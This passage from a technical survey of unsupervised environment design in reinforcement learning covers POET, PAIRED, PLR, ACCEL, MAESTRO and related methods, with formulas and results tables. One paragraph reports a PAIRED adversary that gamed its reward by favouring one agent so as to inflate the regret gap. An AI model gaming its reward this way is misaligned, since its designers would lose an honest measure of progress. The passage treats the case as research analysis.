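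In their maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues used a population of return-minimising generators as a stand-in for POET. This was the closest they could get, because parts of POET are specific to the walker. But the population lacked POET's limits on difficulty and its ranking by novelty, so its failure is weak evidence of how POET would do in a maze.

### Combining novelty with regret

More recent work uses novelty alongside regret to train a single student. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that Enhanced POET's measure needs a whole population of agents, and that a new ranking of agents doesn't show whether a level leads to situations the student has rarely met. Their method, CENIE, measures this directly. It records the student's recent states and actions and fits a probability model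 $p$ to them, built from overlapping bell-shaped clusters. If $X$ is the set of state-action pairs from the student's attempt at a new level, then

$$\text{novelty} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \log p(x).$$

The score is high when the model assigns low probability to what happens in the attempt. Because the record covers only recent training, situations the student has not encountered for a long time count as new again.

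Teoh and colleagues added this score to two regret-based methods, PLR, which stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They set each level's chance of being replayed to a weighted average of one probability based on novelty and another based on regret. ACCEL improved on all eight human-designed test mazes. In a much larger maze, PLR's success rate rose from under 10% to nearly 50%, while ACCEL's hardly changed.

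They also tested novelty alone. On 20 simulated Formula One tracks, PLR averaged a return of 392 with regret, 465 with novelty and 553 with both. With the walker, novelty alone only matched regret in PLR and did worse than regret in ACCEL. Variety evidently helps but is not enough, since PLR with novelty covered more of the possible states and actions than either version of ACCEL but did worse than both on the test levels.

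Novelty may partly overlap with the regret estimate. In the racing task, adding novelty kept the total estimated regret of the stored levels the same or raised it slightly. Teoh and colleagues point out that a student's predictions of its own return are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, and the regret estimate depends on those predictions. Some of the estimated regret may therefore be prediction error rather than real room for improvement.

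### Looking for the failures of one agent

Wang and colleagues suggest that POET could uncover edge cases for self-driving cars. But standard POET doesn't search for the failures of a given agent, because it keeps changing its agents. It also discards levels on which they score very badly, and those may be the levels a tester wants.

The simplest way to test an agent with POET is to run POET first and then try the finished agent on every level POET solved. Another agent with the same body has completed each of these levels, so an impossible level can't explain a failure. The difference between the two agents' scores also gives a minimum estimate of the tested agent's regret, much as the reference policies do in MADRID. However, this method requires a full POET run and, like MADRID, doesn't provide a failure rate.

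A tester could use less compute by keeping the mutation and the novelty ranking but replacing the whole population with the agent under test. Enhanced POET's novelty measure would then stop working, because a ranking of one agent is the same on every level, which makes all distances between levels zero. The tester could add earlier versions of the agent, or use CENIE's measure, which needs only one agent. Either would spread the tests over different kinds of situation, but the tester would still need return or regret to find the failures, because an agent may handle an unfamiliar situation well.

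## PAIRED and the case for maximising regret

A generator trained only to lower the student's return tends to build impossible levels. POET filters these out with score limits that a developer has to set for each task. Dennis and colleagues wanted to avoid both the impossible levels and the hand-set limits, so they trained a second agent alongside the student and had both attempt the same levels. They considered a level useful for training if the second agent could solve it, which shows that the level is possible, and the student could not, which shows that the student has something left to learn.

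PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the student, the antagonist is the second agent, and a third network, the adversary, is the generator. The antagonist has the same view and possible actions as the protagonist. The two are never in a level together, so the antagonist cannot interfere with the protagonist. It counts as an opponent only because the adversary receives more reward when the antagonist does well.

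### One round of training

The adversary also learns by reinforcement learning, and each of its episodes consists of building one level. When building a maze, it observes the whole grid, the current step and 50 random numbers, which let it build a different maze each time. It places the agent first, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so the adversary can build sparse mazes.

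1. The adversary builds a level $\theta$.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on it.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. A reinforcement-learning update changes the protagonist so as to lower this estimate.
5. Another update changes the antagonist so as to raise it.
6. A third update changes the adversary so as to raise it.

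If $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ stand for single episodes of the antagonist and the protagonist, the estimate in step 3 is

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_{\tau^A} U_\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U_\theta(\tau^P)\right].$$

PAIRED estimates regret by using the return from the antagonist's best episode in place of the best possible policy's return. If both agents reach the goal in half their episodes, with a return of 0.8 for success and 0 for failure, each averages 0.4. A policy that always took the successful route would get 0.8, so the protagonist's true regret is 0.4, but the difference between the two agents' mean returns would average zero. If each agent plays four episodes, the antagonist has a 15/16 chance of succeeding at least once. Its best return therefore averages 0.75 and the regret estimate averages 0.35, which is much closer to the true value. In a game with a lot of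 chance, however, the best episode may be a lucky one that no policy could reliably repeat, and the estimate may then be too high.

The table shows what the adversary would earn for four mazes under the usual maze reward, with up to 250 steps per episode.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both arrive, after 25 and 50 steps | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
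| Only the antagonist arrives, after 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, after 200 steps | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The adversary gains nothing by walling in the goal, because the antagonist fails too. It gains little from a maze that both agents solve. Among mazes that only the antagonist solves, it gains most from the one the antagonist solves fastest, since the antagonist's reward falls with every step. The adversary should therefore build the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret on it drops and the adversary has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues expected this to produce a curriculum without anyone having to define difficulty.

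The argument depends on rewarding speed. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1 regardless of the time taken, the adversary would receive the same reward for the last two mazes. "Easiest" here means quickest for the antagonist to finish, which may not be the easiest for the protagonist to learn.

The two agents can train on either the regret estimate or the maze's ordinary reward. The choice makes no difference in principle, because neither agent can change the other's return, but random variation in the other agent's return makes the regret estimate noisy in practice. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained on the ordinary reward learned to complete longer mazes.

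PAIRED could also test a finished agent. With the protagonist frozen, only the adversary and the antagonist would keep learning, and each failure they found would come with a recording of the antagonist succeeding on the same level. Dennis and colleagues used PAIRED only for training, so they have no results on how well this would work.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Two theorems support the choice of regret. Theorem 1 is about the minimax regret rule, regardless of how one finds the policy. Suppose every outcome is either a success, with a return between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, with a return between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The theorem has three conditions.

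- The worst success beats the best failure by a gap $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max} > 0$.
- Successes differ from one another by less than $C$, and so do failures.
- Some policy $\pi^*$ succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Minimax regret then selects a policy that also succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares $\pi^*$ with any policy that fails on a solvable level. On solvable levels, $\pi^*$ succeeds, so its regret is at most $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$, which is less than $C$. On unsolvable levels, every policy fails, so the regret of $\pi^*$ is at most $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$, which is also less than $C$. Its largest regret is therefore below $C$. A policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most $F_{\max}$ where it could have earned at least $S_{\min}$, so its regret there is at least $C$, and it cannot have the smallest maximum regret. The payoff tables in the same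 paper show that neither maximin nor averaging over levels offers this guarantee.

The maze's own reward violates the condition on the spread of successes. Even before discounting, successes earn between 0.1 and 1, a spread of 0.9, while the worst success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. In the earlier example with policies P and Q, suppose the route through the hard maze is so long that the best achievable return is 0.2, and Q achieves it. P gets lost there, so its largest regret is now 0.2. Q still has a regret of 0.3 in the easy mazes because it is slow. Minimax regret therefore picks P, although P fails a maze that Q can solve. If discounting were negligible, rewarding success with between 0.6 and 1 would prevent this and still leave some reward for speed.

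### Why the antagonist and the adversary must cooperate

Theorem 2 connects minimax regret with PAIRED. It assumes that the three networks have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can improve its score by changing alone. It also assumes that the antagonist and the adversary could not improve by changing together. Under these conditions, the protagonist's policy minimises

$$\max_{\pi^A,\, \theta} \left[ U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P) \right].$$

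To prove this, Dennis and colleagues treat the antagonist and the adversary as a single player who chooses both a level and a policy for it. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum. In an equilibrium of such a game, each side does as well as it can against the other's best reply. The combined player's best reply is to pick the level where the protagonist falls furthest short of optimal play and play it perfectly. The expression above is then the protagonist's largest true regret, which its equilibrium policy makes as small as possible.

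Without the cooperation condition, an equilibrium can be useless. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both stand still in every maze, and the adversary always walls in the goal. Neither agent can do better in that maze, and the adversary can't do better by building a different one, since both agents would still stand still. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist can't solve any maze. The antagonist and adversary could do better only by changing together, with the adversary building an open maze and the antagonist walking to the goal.

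Dennis and colleagues saw training fail in much this way when they tried an adversary that went through the grid tile by tile, placing the agent, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The longest routes that protagonists learned to complete averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual design. The researchers suspect that such an adversary, before training, builds mostly impossible mazes, so the agents learn nothing and the adversary receives no regret to learn from. Jiang's complaint that the results of domain randomization depend on how the level-building code is written therefore applies to PAIRED too.

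Dennis and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no cooperation. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy, so the estimated regret cannot be above zero on the level the adversary chose. The adversary chose the level with the highest estimated regret, so the estimate cannot be above zero on any other level either. This guarantee is stronger when the antagonist performs better.

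Mead and colleagues found a case where the antagonist was too weak to give a good estimate of regret. They added a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door, but in a few it has to fetch the key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so if neither has needed the key before, both will probably fail a maze that requires it. The estimated regret is then near zero although the true regret is high, so the adversary gets almost no reward for building such mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED performed extremely poorly in hand-designed mazes that required the key.

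Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem, which is that learning with several agents may not converge to an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that with neural networks the objective is nonconvex-nonconcave, so it lacks the convex-concave structure that makes such games easier to solve.

### Results in the maze and with the hopping robot

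PAIRED's adversary first built mazes with few blocks and short routes to the goal, then gradually made the routes longer. The protagonists learned to complete longer routes than agents trained with domain randomization or a return-minimising adversary, as expected given the PAIRED adversary's incentive to build the easiest unsolved maze.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes not used in training. They trained five agents per method, each from a different random seed, and gave each agent ten trials per maze. Agents from all three methods did fairly well with an unfamiliar number of scattered blocks, though those trained with the return-minimising adversary were weaker when there were 50 blocks. The differences were larger in the human-designed layouts with long routes.

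| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED clearly did best, but its agents still failed in three out of five trials in the labyrinth and four out of five in the other maze. Both mazes are solvable, so the trained agents are far from a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. According to Jiang, these scores came after 3 billion training steps.

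The percentages are less certain than 50 trials per maze would suggest, because an agent that fails a maze once will often fail it again. When other researchers later reran the experiment, five PAIRED agents solved the labyrinth in 46% of trials, with a standard error of 23 percentage points. An error that large means some agents solved it nearly every time and others almost never. The 40% in the original test may depend heavily on which five agents training happened to produce.

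Dennis and colleagues also needed some human help to choose the settings, which they compared on a separate set of layouts that included another labyrinth and another maze. They searched the same range of settings for the return-minimising adversary, so this did not favour PAIRED, but a developer who didn't know what the test mazes looked like could not have tuned the agents this way. Dennis and colleagues attribute the test scores to the more complex training mazes. This is plausible, but the test scores come from runs with the settings that did best in these checks, and they measured route length during training in runs with different settings.

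PAIRED was also tested with two other ways of estimating regret. One used a population of agents and subtracted the population's mean return from the best agent's return. The other used two agents and treated whichever did better on a level as the antagonist. Both beat domain randomization and the return-minimising adversary in the difficult mazes, but did worse than the original version of PAIRED. Their worse performance fits the condition in Theorem 2, because neither has a fixed antagonist for the adversary to cooperate with, but a few runs in one environment are weak evidence.

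In the hopper experiment, the adversary twisted the joints of a simulated one-legged robot at every time step. The agents first trained for 100 rounds without the adversary. Its strength then rose over 300 rounds from a tenth of the robot's to equal the robot's, and training continued at full strength. The return-minimising adversary drove the robot's return to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary also lowered the return but left the task feasible, since it would have earned no reward if the antagonist had fallen too. The PAIRED agents coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

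This is useful evidence that maximising regret can replace a carefully tuned limit on the adversary's force. It doesn't show that PAIRED beats a return-minimising adversary with a well-tuned limit, because that limit was deliberately removed for the comparison.

### Why the adversary is hard to train

Later researchers often had trouble reproducing PAIRED's advantage. In Mead and colleagues' standard maze, without the key and door, it did about as well as domain randomization. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the trouble to the difficulty of training the adversary. The adversary receives a single reward after placing every object, so it can't easily learn which placements mattered. The same maze also earns a different reward later in training, because both agents have changed. And with 169 tiles to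 choose from at each placement, the adversary can try only a tiny fraction of the possible mazes.

The adversary settled too early on a narrow range of designs. In theory, its mazes should get harder as the protagonist improves, but it used fewer and fewer blocks and often left the grid empty, so the protagonist had little chance to practise navigation.

A different failure occurred in a racing game, where the adversary draws a track by placing 12 points. Early in training, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist never caught up. The adversary then drew simpler tracks, and regret stayed high because the antagonist kept doing well on them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

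The racing failure shows a gap in the original idea. The antagonist could solve every one of those round tracks and the protagonist could not, yet the protagonist learned almost nothing from them. The antagonist's success proves that a solution exists, but the protagonist may be far from finding it by trial and error.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first gave the adversary and both agents a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability more evenly over possible actions, so that they would keep exploring. The second penalised the protagonist when its action probabilities differed from the antagonist's, so that it could learn from an agent that can already solve the level. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

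They trained agents on mazes with 25 blocks, on mazes with up to 60 blocks, and on racing tracks. The next table gives the average success rate in 12 test mazes and the average return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The last row gives the results of a replay method for comparison. This method is Robust PLR, a later version of PLR, for the 25-block mazes and the tracks, and ACCEL for the mazes with up to 60 blocks.

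| Method | 25 blocks | Up to 60 blocks | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| With bonus and one-way copying | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| With bonus and two-way copying | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Replay method | 64% | 61% | 531 |

The entropy bonus helped everywhere and seems to be the more important remedy. Copying was unreliable without it. Two-way copying alone cut the success rate to 11% in the mazes with up to 60 blocks. If copying makes the two agents too similar, the adversary may also lose the difference in returns that it learns from.

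With the right additions, PAIRED came close to the replay methods in the mazes and beat Robust PLR on the tracks. But the best combination was different each time, so a developer would have to search for it on every new task. Mediratta and colleagues also chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 test tracks, which probably inflates the improved scores a little. On the other hand, in the mazes with up to 60 blocks, their PAIRED agents trained for 250 million steps, compared with 400 million for ACCEL.

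An adversary that acts throughout an episode can also go wrong by treating the two agents differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' firsthand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. Their PAIRED adversary made the task easier for the antagonist than for the protagonist. This widened the gap between the agents' scores and so raised the adversary's reward, but the gap no longer showed how much better the protagonist could have done on the same level. The researchers did not fully establish how the adversary told the agents apart. The two may have begun to visit different states, which would have let the adversary push harder in those typical of the protagonist. This could not happen in Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment, where the adversary observed only the time step and applied the same forces to both agents.

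Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with random edits to stored levels, as in ACCEL, while still measuring regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. This raised PAIRED's success rate in the mazes with up to 60 blocks from 21% to 50%. In a separate comparison with ten agents per method, random edits combined with one-way copying reached 79%, compared with 75% for ACCEL. ACCEL had scored 61% in the first comparison, so the four-point lead means little. Still, these results suggest that PAIRED's estimate of regret is usable and that much of the difficulty lies in training a network to find levels with high estimated regret. Even without the learned adversary, the antagonist roughly doubles the amount of agent training, and *PACE* (2026) presents PLR as a response to that inefficiency.

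## Replaying and editing levels: PLR and ACCEL

PAIRED's adversary improves through many small updates, so it responds slowly when the student masters something. A random generator needs no training. The student learns little from most random levels, but prioritized level replay (PLR) tries the student on each one, stores the most useful and brings them back for practice. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (*Prioritized Level Replay*, 2020) designed PLR for simulators whose level-building code they could not control. It only needs a way to return to an earlier level, such as reusing the level's random seed.

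### How PLR chooses a level

At the start of each episode, PLR decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by estimating how much the student could still learn there. If the level space is too large to store every level, PLR keeps only the highest-scoring ones in a level buffer, which held 4,000 levels in the maze experiments.

PLR replays level $i$ with probability

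$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

The first part favours levels with high scores. The highest score has rank 1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the preference stronger. The second part favours levels the student has not played for a long time, where $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which the student last played level $i$.

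Suppose the buffer holds three levels, ranked first to third by score, which the student last played 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago. With $\beta = \rho = 0.3$, the scores alone would give replay probabilities of 89%, 9% and 2%. Mixing in staleness changes these to 64%, 12% and 24%. The third level's probability rises because its score may be out of date. On ProcGen, PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness.

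Across the 16 ProcGen games, with 200 training levels each, PLR raised the average return on unseen levels by 28% compared with uniform sampling. The effect varied a lot between games, with returns rising from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but only from 2.8 to 2.9 in Heist, where Keshari later found no sign of transfer to held-out levels. In one difficult maze task, a PLR student with access to 6,000 levels did better than a uniformly trained student with access to all 4 billion or so.

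### Estimating regret without a second agent

PLR scores levels using the part of the student's network that predicts the return the student will collect from its current position. The original score is the average size of the prediction errors. These errors are small on levels the student has mastered, and also on levels far beyond its ability, where it always fails and learns to predict failure. They are largest on levels where the student sometimes succeeds.

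Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, object that this score does not generally correspond to regret and can favour policies with highly variable results. They use two other scores. The first, positive value loss, counts only the occasions when the student did better than it predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

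$V(s_t)$ is the return the student predicts at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward it receives there, and $\delta_t$ measures how much better that step went than predicted. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps.

Suppose the student predicts returns of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 over a three-step episode and receives a reward of 0.8 at the end. If $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the inner sum at each step is the return from that step onward minus the prediction, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The score is their average, 0.43. If the student makes the same predictions but receives no reward, all three differences are negative and the score is 0.

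The second score, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the predictions with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the student has ever achieved on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

If the student once achieved 0.9 on this level, the differences are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, and the score is 0.53. The score stays at 0.53 even if the latest attempt fails, as long as the predictions don't change. So a level that the student once solved but can no longer solve keeps a high score.

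Neither score requires an antagonist, but both depend on the student's own performance. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 0.9 and the student has never reached the goal. The student predicts a return of about 0 and its best return is 0, so both scores are near 0 although its true regret is 0.9. Low scores keep impossible mazes out of the buffer, but they also keep out solvable mazes that the student has never solved. PAIRED had the same problem with the key and the locked door, and later researchers found more evidence that these scores fail to capture regret.

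The scores are also poorly suited to testing a finished agent. Positive value loss is zero when the agent does worse than it predicted throughout an episode, so a ranking by this score would miss many plain failures. Maximum Monte Carlo can find levels that the agent solves only occasionally, provided the tester runs the agent on each level several times. A tester would need something like MADRID's reference policies to find solvable levels on which the agent always fails.

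### Why robust PLR trains on fewer levels

In the original PLR, the student trains on every level it plays, including new ones that turn out to have low scores. Jiang and colleagues analyse this as a game with two teachers. With probability $p$, the student trains on a level from a teacher that maximises regret, and with probability $1-p$ on a random one. They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is at most

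$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

above the lowest achievable, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training levels are random, this limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The limit reaches zero only when $p = 1$.

They also construct an example in which random levels do harm. The version below is their general formula with numbers filled in. The student must commit to a policy without knowing which level it faces, though it may choose between policies at random.

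| Policy | Level A | Level B | Every other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret choice is to play policies 1 and 2 half the time each, for a regret of 0.5 on levels A and B and 0.3 elsewhere. Suppose half the training levels are A or B, in equal numbers, and the rest are drawn at random from a very large set of other levels. Policy 1 then has an average reward of 0.25 and policy 3 has 0.30, so the student learns to mix policies 3 and 4, and its regret on A and B rises to 0.7. If it trains only on A and B, policy 1 averages 0.5 and policy 3 still averages 0.3, so the student returns to policies 1 and 2.

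Robust PLR therefore doesn't update the student on new levels. The student plays them only so that the algorithm can score them, and trains only on levels replayed from the buffer. With this change, the student follows a minimax regret policy at a Nash equilibrium. As with PAIRED, the proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also assumes that the teacher finds the level with the highest true regret, whereas the real algorithm uses estimated regret to choose among levels that the random generator happens to have produced.

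### Results in mazes and on race tracks

Jiang and colleagues compared both forms of PLR with domain randomization and PAIRED. They also combined PLR and PAIRED into REPAIRED, in which PAIRED's adversary replaces the random generator and each of the two agents trains only on levels from its own buffer. Because both the adversary and the level selection maximise regret, REPAIRED has the same guarantee at equilibrium as robust PLR.

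They trained ten agents per method. The table gives the average success rate in eight test mazes, rounded to the nearest ten percent, and the average return on the 20 Formula One tracks.

| Method | Mazes | Race tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 40% | 341 |
| PAIRED | 20% | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 40% | 293 |
| PLR | 50% | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 60% | 534 |

Robust PLR did best on both tasks, although it made only half as many updates as PLR. When it trained for twice as long in the maze to match PLR's number of updates, it reached 70%. Replay helped PAIRED a great deal, but the combination, REPAIRED, still did worse than a random generator with replay. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a level's regret may depend on only a few of its features, in which case random search can find good levels quickly.

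The maze results come from levels with at most 25 blocks. When the generators could place 50, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Jiang and colleagues add that Dennis and colleagues had limited their domain randomization baseline to 25 blocks. That probably explains much of the baseline's failure in the human-designed mazes. Jiang and colleagues left the 50-block setting out of their main comparison because the methods' results there were too similar. This is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but a developer with this maze could have got most of the benefit of replay by allowing more blocks.

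### ACCEL: editing good levels

PLR can only select from the levels its generator produces. Placing walls at random almost never creates a straight wall with one doorway, so PLR would very rarely get such a maze. It also can't take a stored maze with half a wall and complete it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which extends robust PLR by editing stored levels.

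1. A generator produces simple levels, such as empty mazes or nearly flat ground for the walker from the POET experiments.
2. The student plays them without training, and those with high positive value loss enter the buffer.
3. ACCEL draws a level from the buffer, and the student trains on it.
4. ACCEL makes a copy with a few random edits. In the maze, it makes five edits, which add or remove blocks or move the goal. For the walker, it makes three, each of which raises or lowers one of eight terrain parameters by a small amount.
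5. The student plays the edited copy without training, and the copy enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

ACCEL repeats these steps throughout training and spends most of its time on steps 3 to 5. Like POET, it builds complicated levels by altering simpler ones, but it trains only one student and uses the regret estimate instead of POET's limits of 50 and 300 points.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, but one block in a doorway can seal off the goal. The student then fails, the edited copy gets a low score, and ACCEL discards it after one episode. Edits can also produce mazes that look alike from the starting position but require different routes. A student that trains on several of them can't rely on recognising a maze from its first observation.

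The levels in the buffer became harder as the student improved. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested four saved versions of the student on it. All four could solve the generation 27 maze, but only the two that had trained longest did well on the generation 63 maze.

The next table gives each method's average success rate in 12 test mazes, based on five agents, and its average return on six walker terrains, based on ten agents. PLR here is the robust form.

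| Method | Mazes | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising adversary | 5% | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues took the maze scores for PAIRED and the return-minimising adversary from the 2021 experiments instead of rerunning the two methods, so ACCEL's lead over them is less certain than its lead over PLR.

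Starting from simple levels made little difference in the maze but accounted for much of ACCEL's lead with the walker. This approach requires a designer to know which levels are simple, which Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge may not always be possible. Editing also helped by itself. In a shorter maze experiment, ACCEL solved 79% of trials, compared with 58% when the researchers replaced each edited level with another random one. An editor trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score reached 74%, so learning to design levels again had no advantage over random changes.

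ACCEL's advantage shrank on much larger mazes. At 51 by 51 tiles, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of trials and PLR agents in 25%. At 101 by 101, the success rates were 8% for ACCEL and 4% for PLR.

### Comparisons with POET and later tests

ACCEL is one answer to the problem that POET produces specialists. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained walkers on the five terrain parameters from the POET experiments and tested them on random levels that passed all three of POET's difficulty thresholds. ACCEL's agents solved 12% of these levels, and PLR's solved 1%. With the larger set of eight parameters, ACCEL produced and solved levels about as difficult as POET's, using less than 0.5% as many training steps as POET.

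However, ACCEL's average success rate was between 0% and 12% on levels generated with the same settings as six of POET's hardest. This test was stricter than POET's own, because ACCEL's agents faced a new layout on every attempt, while each POET specialist had to solve only one fixed layout. Still, a developer who needs to solve one extreme level may be better off with a specialist.

In later benchmarks, some of the gains from replay and editing have shrunk or reversed. After Mediratta and colleagues changed how PAIRED was trained, it became competitive with the replay methods and sometimes beat them. The early comparisons are therefore weak evidence against PAIRED's objective itself.

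### Adding opponents, diffusion models and tasks

Many later methods build on PLR's buffer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses robust PLR and a level-editing method similar to ACCEL to study agents that remain capable in new levels but pursue the wrong goal. Other researchers have changed what the buffer stores or how new levels are generated.

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) gives an example with four levels and three opponents. When the level with the highest average regret is paired with the opponent with the highest average regret, the student's regret is only 0.4, but another pair has a regret of 0.6. A generator that chose levels and opponents separately by their average regret would miss this second pair.

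MAESTRO therefore stores pairs of levels and opponents. It regularly saves a frozen copy of the student as a future opponent and gives each copy its own level buffer. Because the copies don't change, an old score can go out of date only when the student changes. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret, but gives every other opponent a minimum probability of being picked.

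Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a two-player laser-tag game and a two-car race, on human-designed levels that the agents had not trained on. It beat all six combinations of a standard level-selection method (domain randomization or robust PLR) and a standard opponent-selection method. On average over seven of these levels, its agents also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the level being tested. In laser tag, MAESTRO's training levels shifted from larger grids towards smaller ones as the opponents improved, since a small grid forces the players to meet more often.

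Another approach replaces random generation with a diffusion model, a network that produces an example by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *TRACED* describes one such method, ADD, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2024. ADD trains the diffusion model on uniformly sampled levels. A separate network learns to predict the student's returns, and ADD uses these predictions to estimate regret. At each step of noise removal, it adjusts the unfinished level to increase the estimated regret. This avoids the slow reinforcement learning needed to train PAIRED's adversary, but the quality of the levels is limited by the accuracy of the predicted returns.

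These methods all keep the student's task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies the task as well as the level. Its method, ATLAS, stores pairs, each made up of a level and a task such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". It represents each task as a small diagram of stages, with a reward of 1 for completing the last stage. Many random pairs are impossible, because a task may require a red door in a level that has no doors.

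ATLAS can use either robust PLR or ACCEL to choose pairs of tasks and levels. Its version of ACCEL edits tasks as well as levels, and can also create new problems from partial success. For example, if the task is to reach a ball and then a square, and the student reaches only the ball, ATLAS can create an easier problem that ends at the ball or a new one that starts from where the student stopped.

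Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost none of a large sample of random problems. Both versions of ATLAS did far better, with similar average success rates. The ACCEL version did better on the problems where agents were weakest and learned faster early on, but both versions ended at about the same level on 150 hand-designed problems. The ACCEL version also did well when it started from single rooms with one object and a one-stage task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues deliberately sampled tasks and levels independently, which made most random pairs impossible. ATLAS's large advantage over domain randomization therefore applies where solvable problems are rare, and would probably be smaller where a designer can rule out most impossible pairs in advance.

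## The case for levels the agent solves only sometimes

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the regret estimates in PLR and ACCEL mostly pick levels the student has already mastered. They propose training on levels the student solves only sometimes.

### Learnability

A level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student solves it. The table compares learnability with regret on a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

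| Success rate $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two objectives match on mastered levels and differ most on levels the student never solves. Rutherford and colleagues interpret the formula as the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to learn from, times the room left for improvement, $1-p$. They take the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that picking the most learnable level gives the largest expected improvement at each training step in two simple settings.

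The same product appears in the gradient that reinforcement learning follows. For each attempt at a level, let $g$ be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which is the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Averaged over all attempts, $g$ is zero, because the probabilities must still add up to one. If $g_s$ and $g_f$ are the averages over successful and failed attempts, then $p\,g_s + (1-p)\,g_f = 0$, and the gradient of the success rate is

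$$\nabla p = p\,g_s = p(1-p)\,(g_s - g_f).$$

On average, then, a level that the student always fails gives it no direction to improve in, even if the level's regret is high. The formula also includes how much the successful attempts differ from the failed ones, which learnability leaves out.

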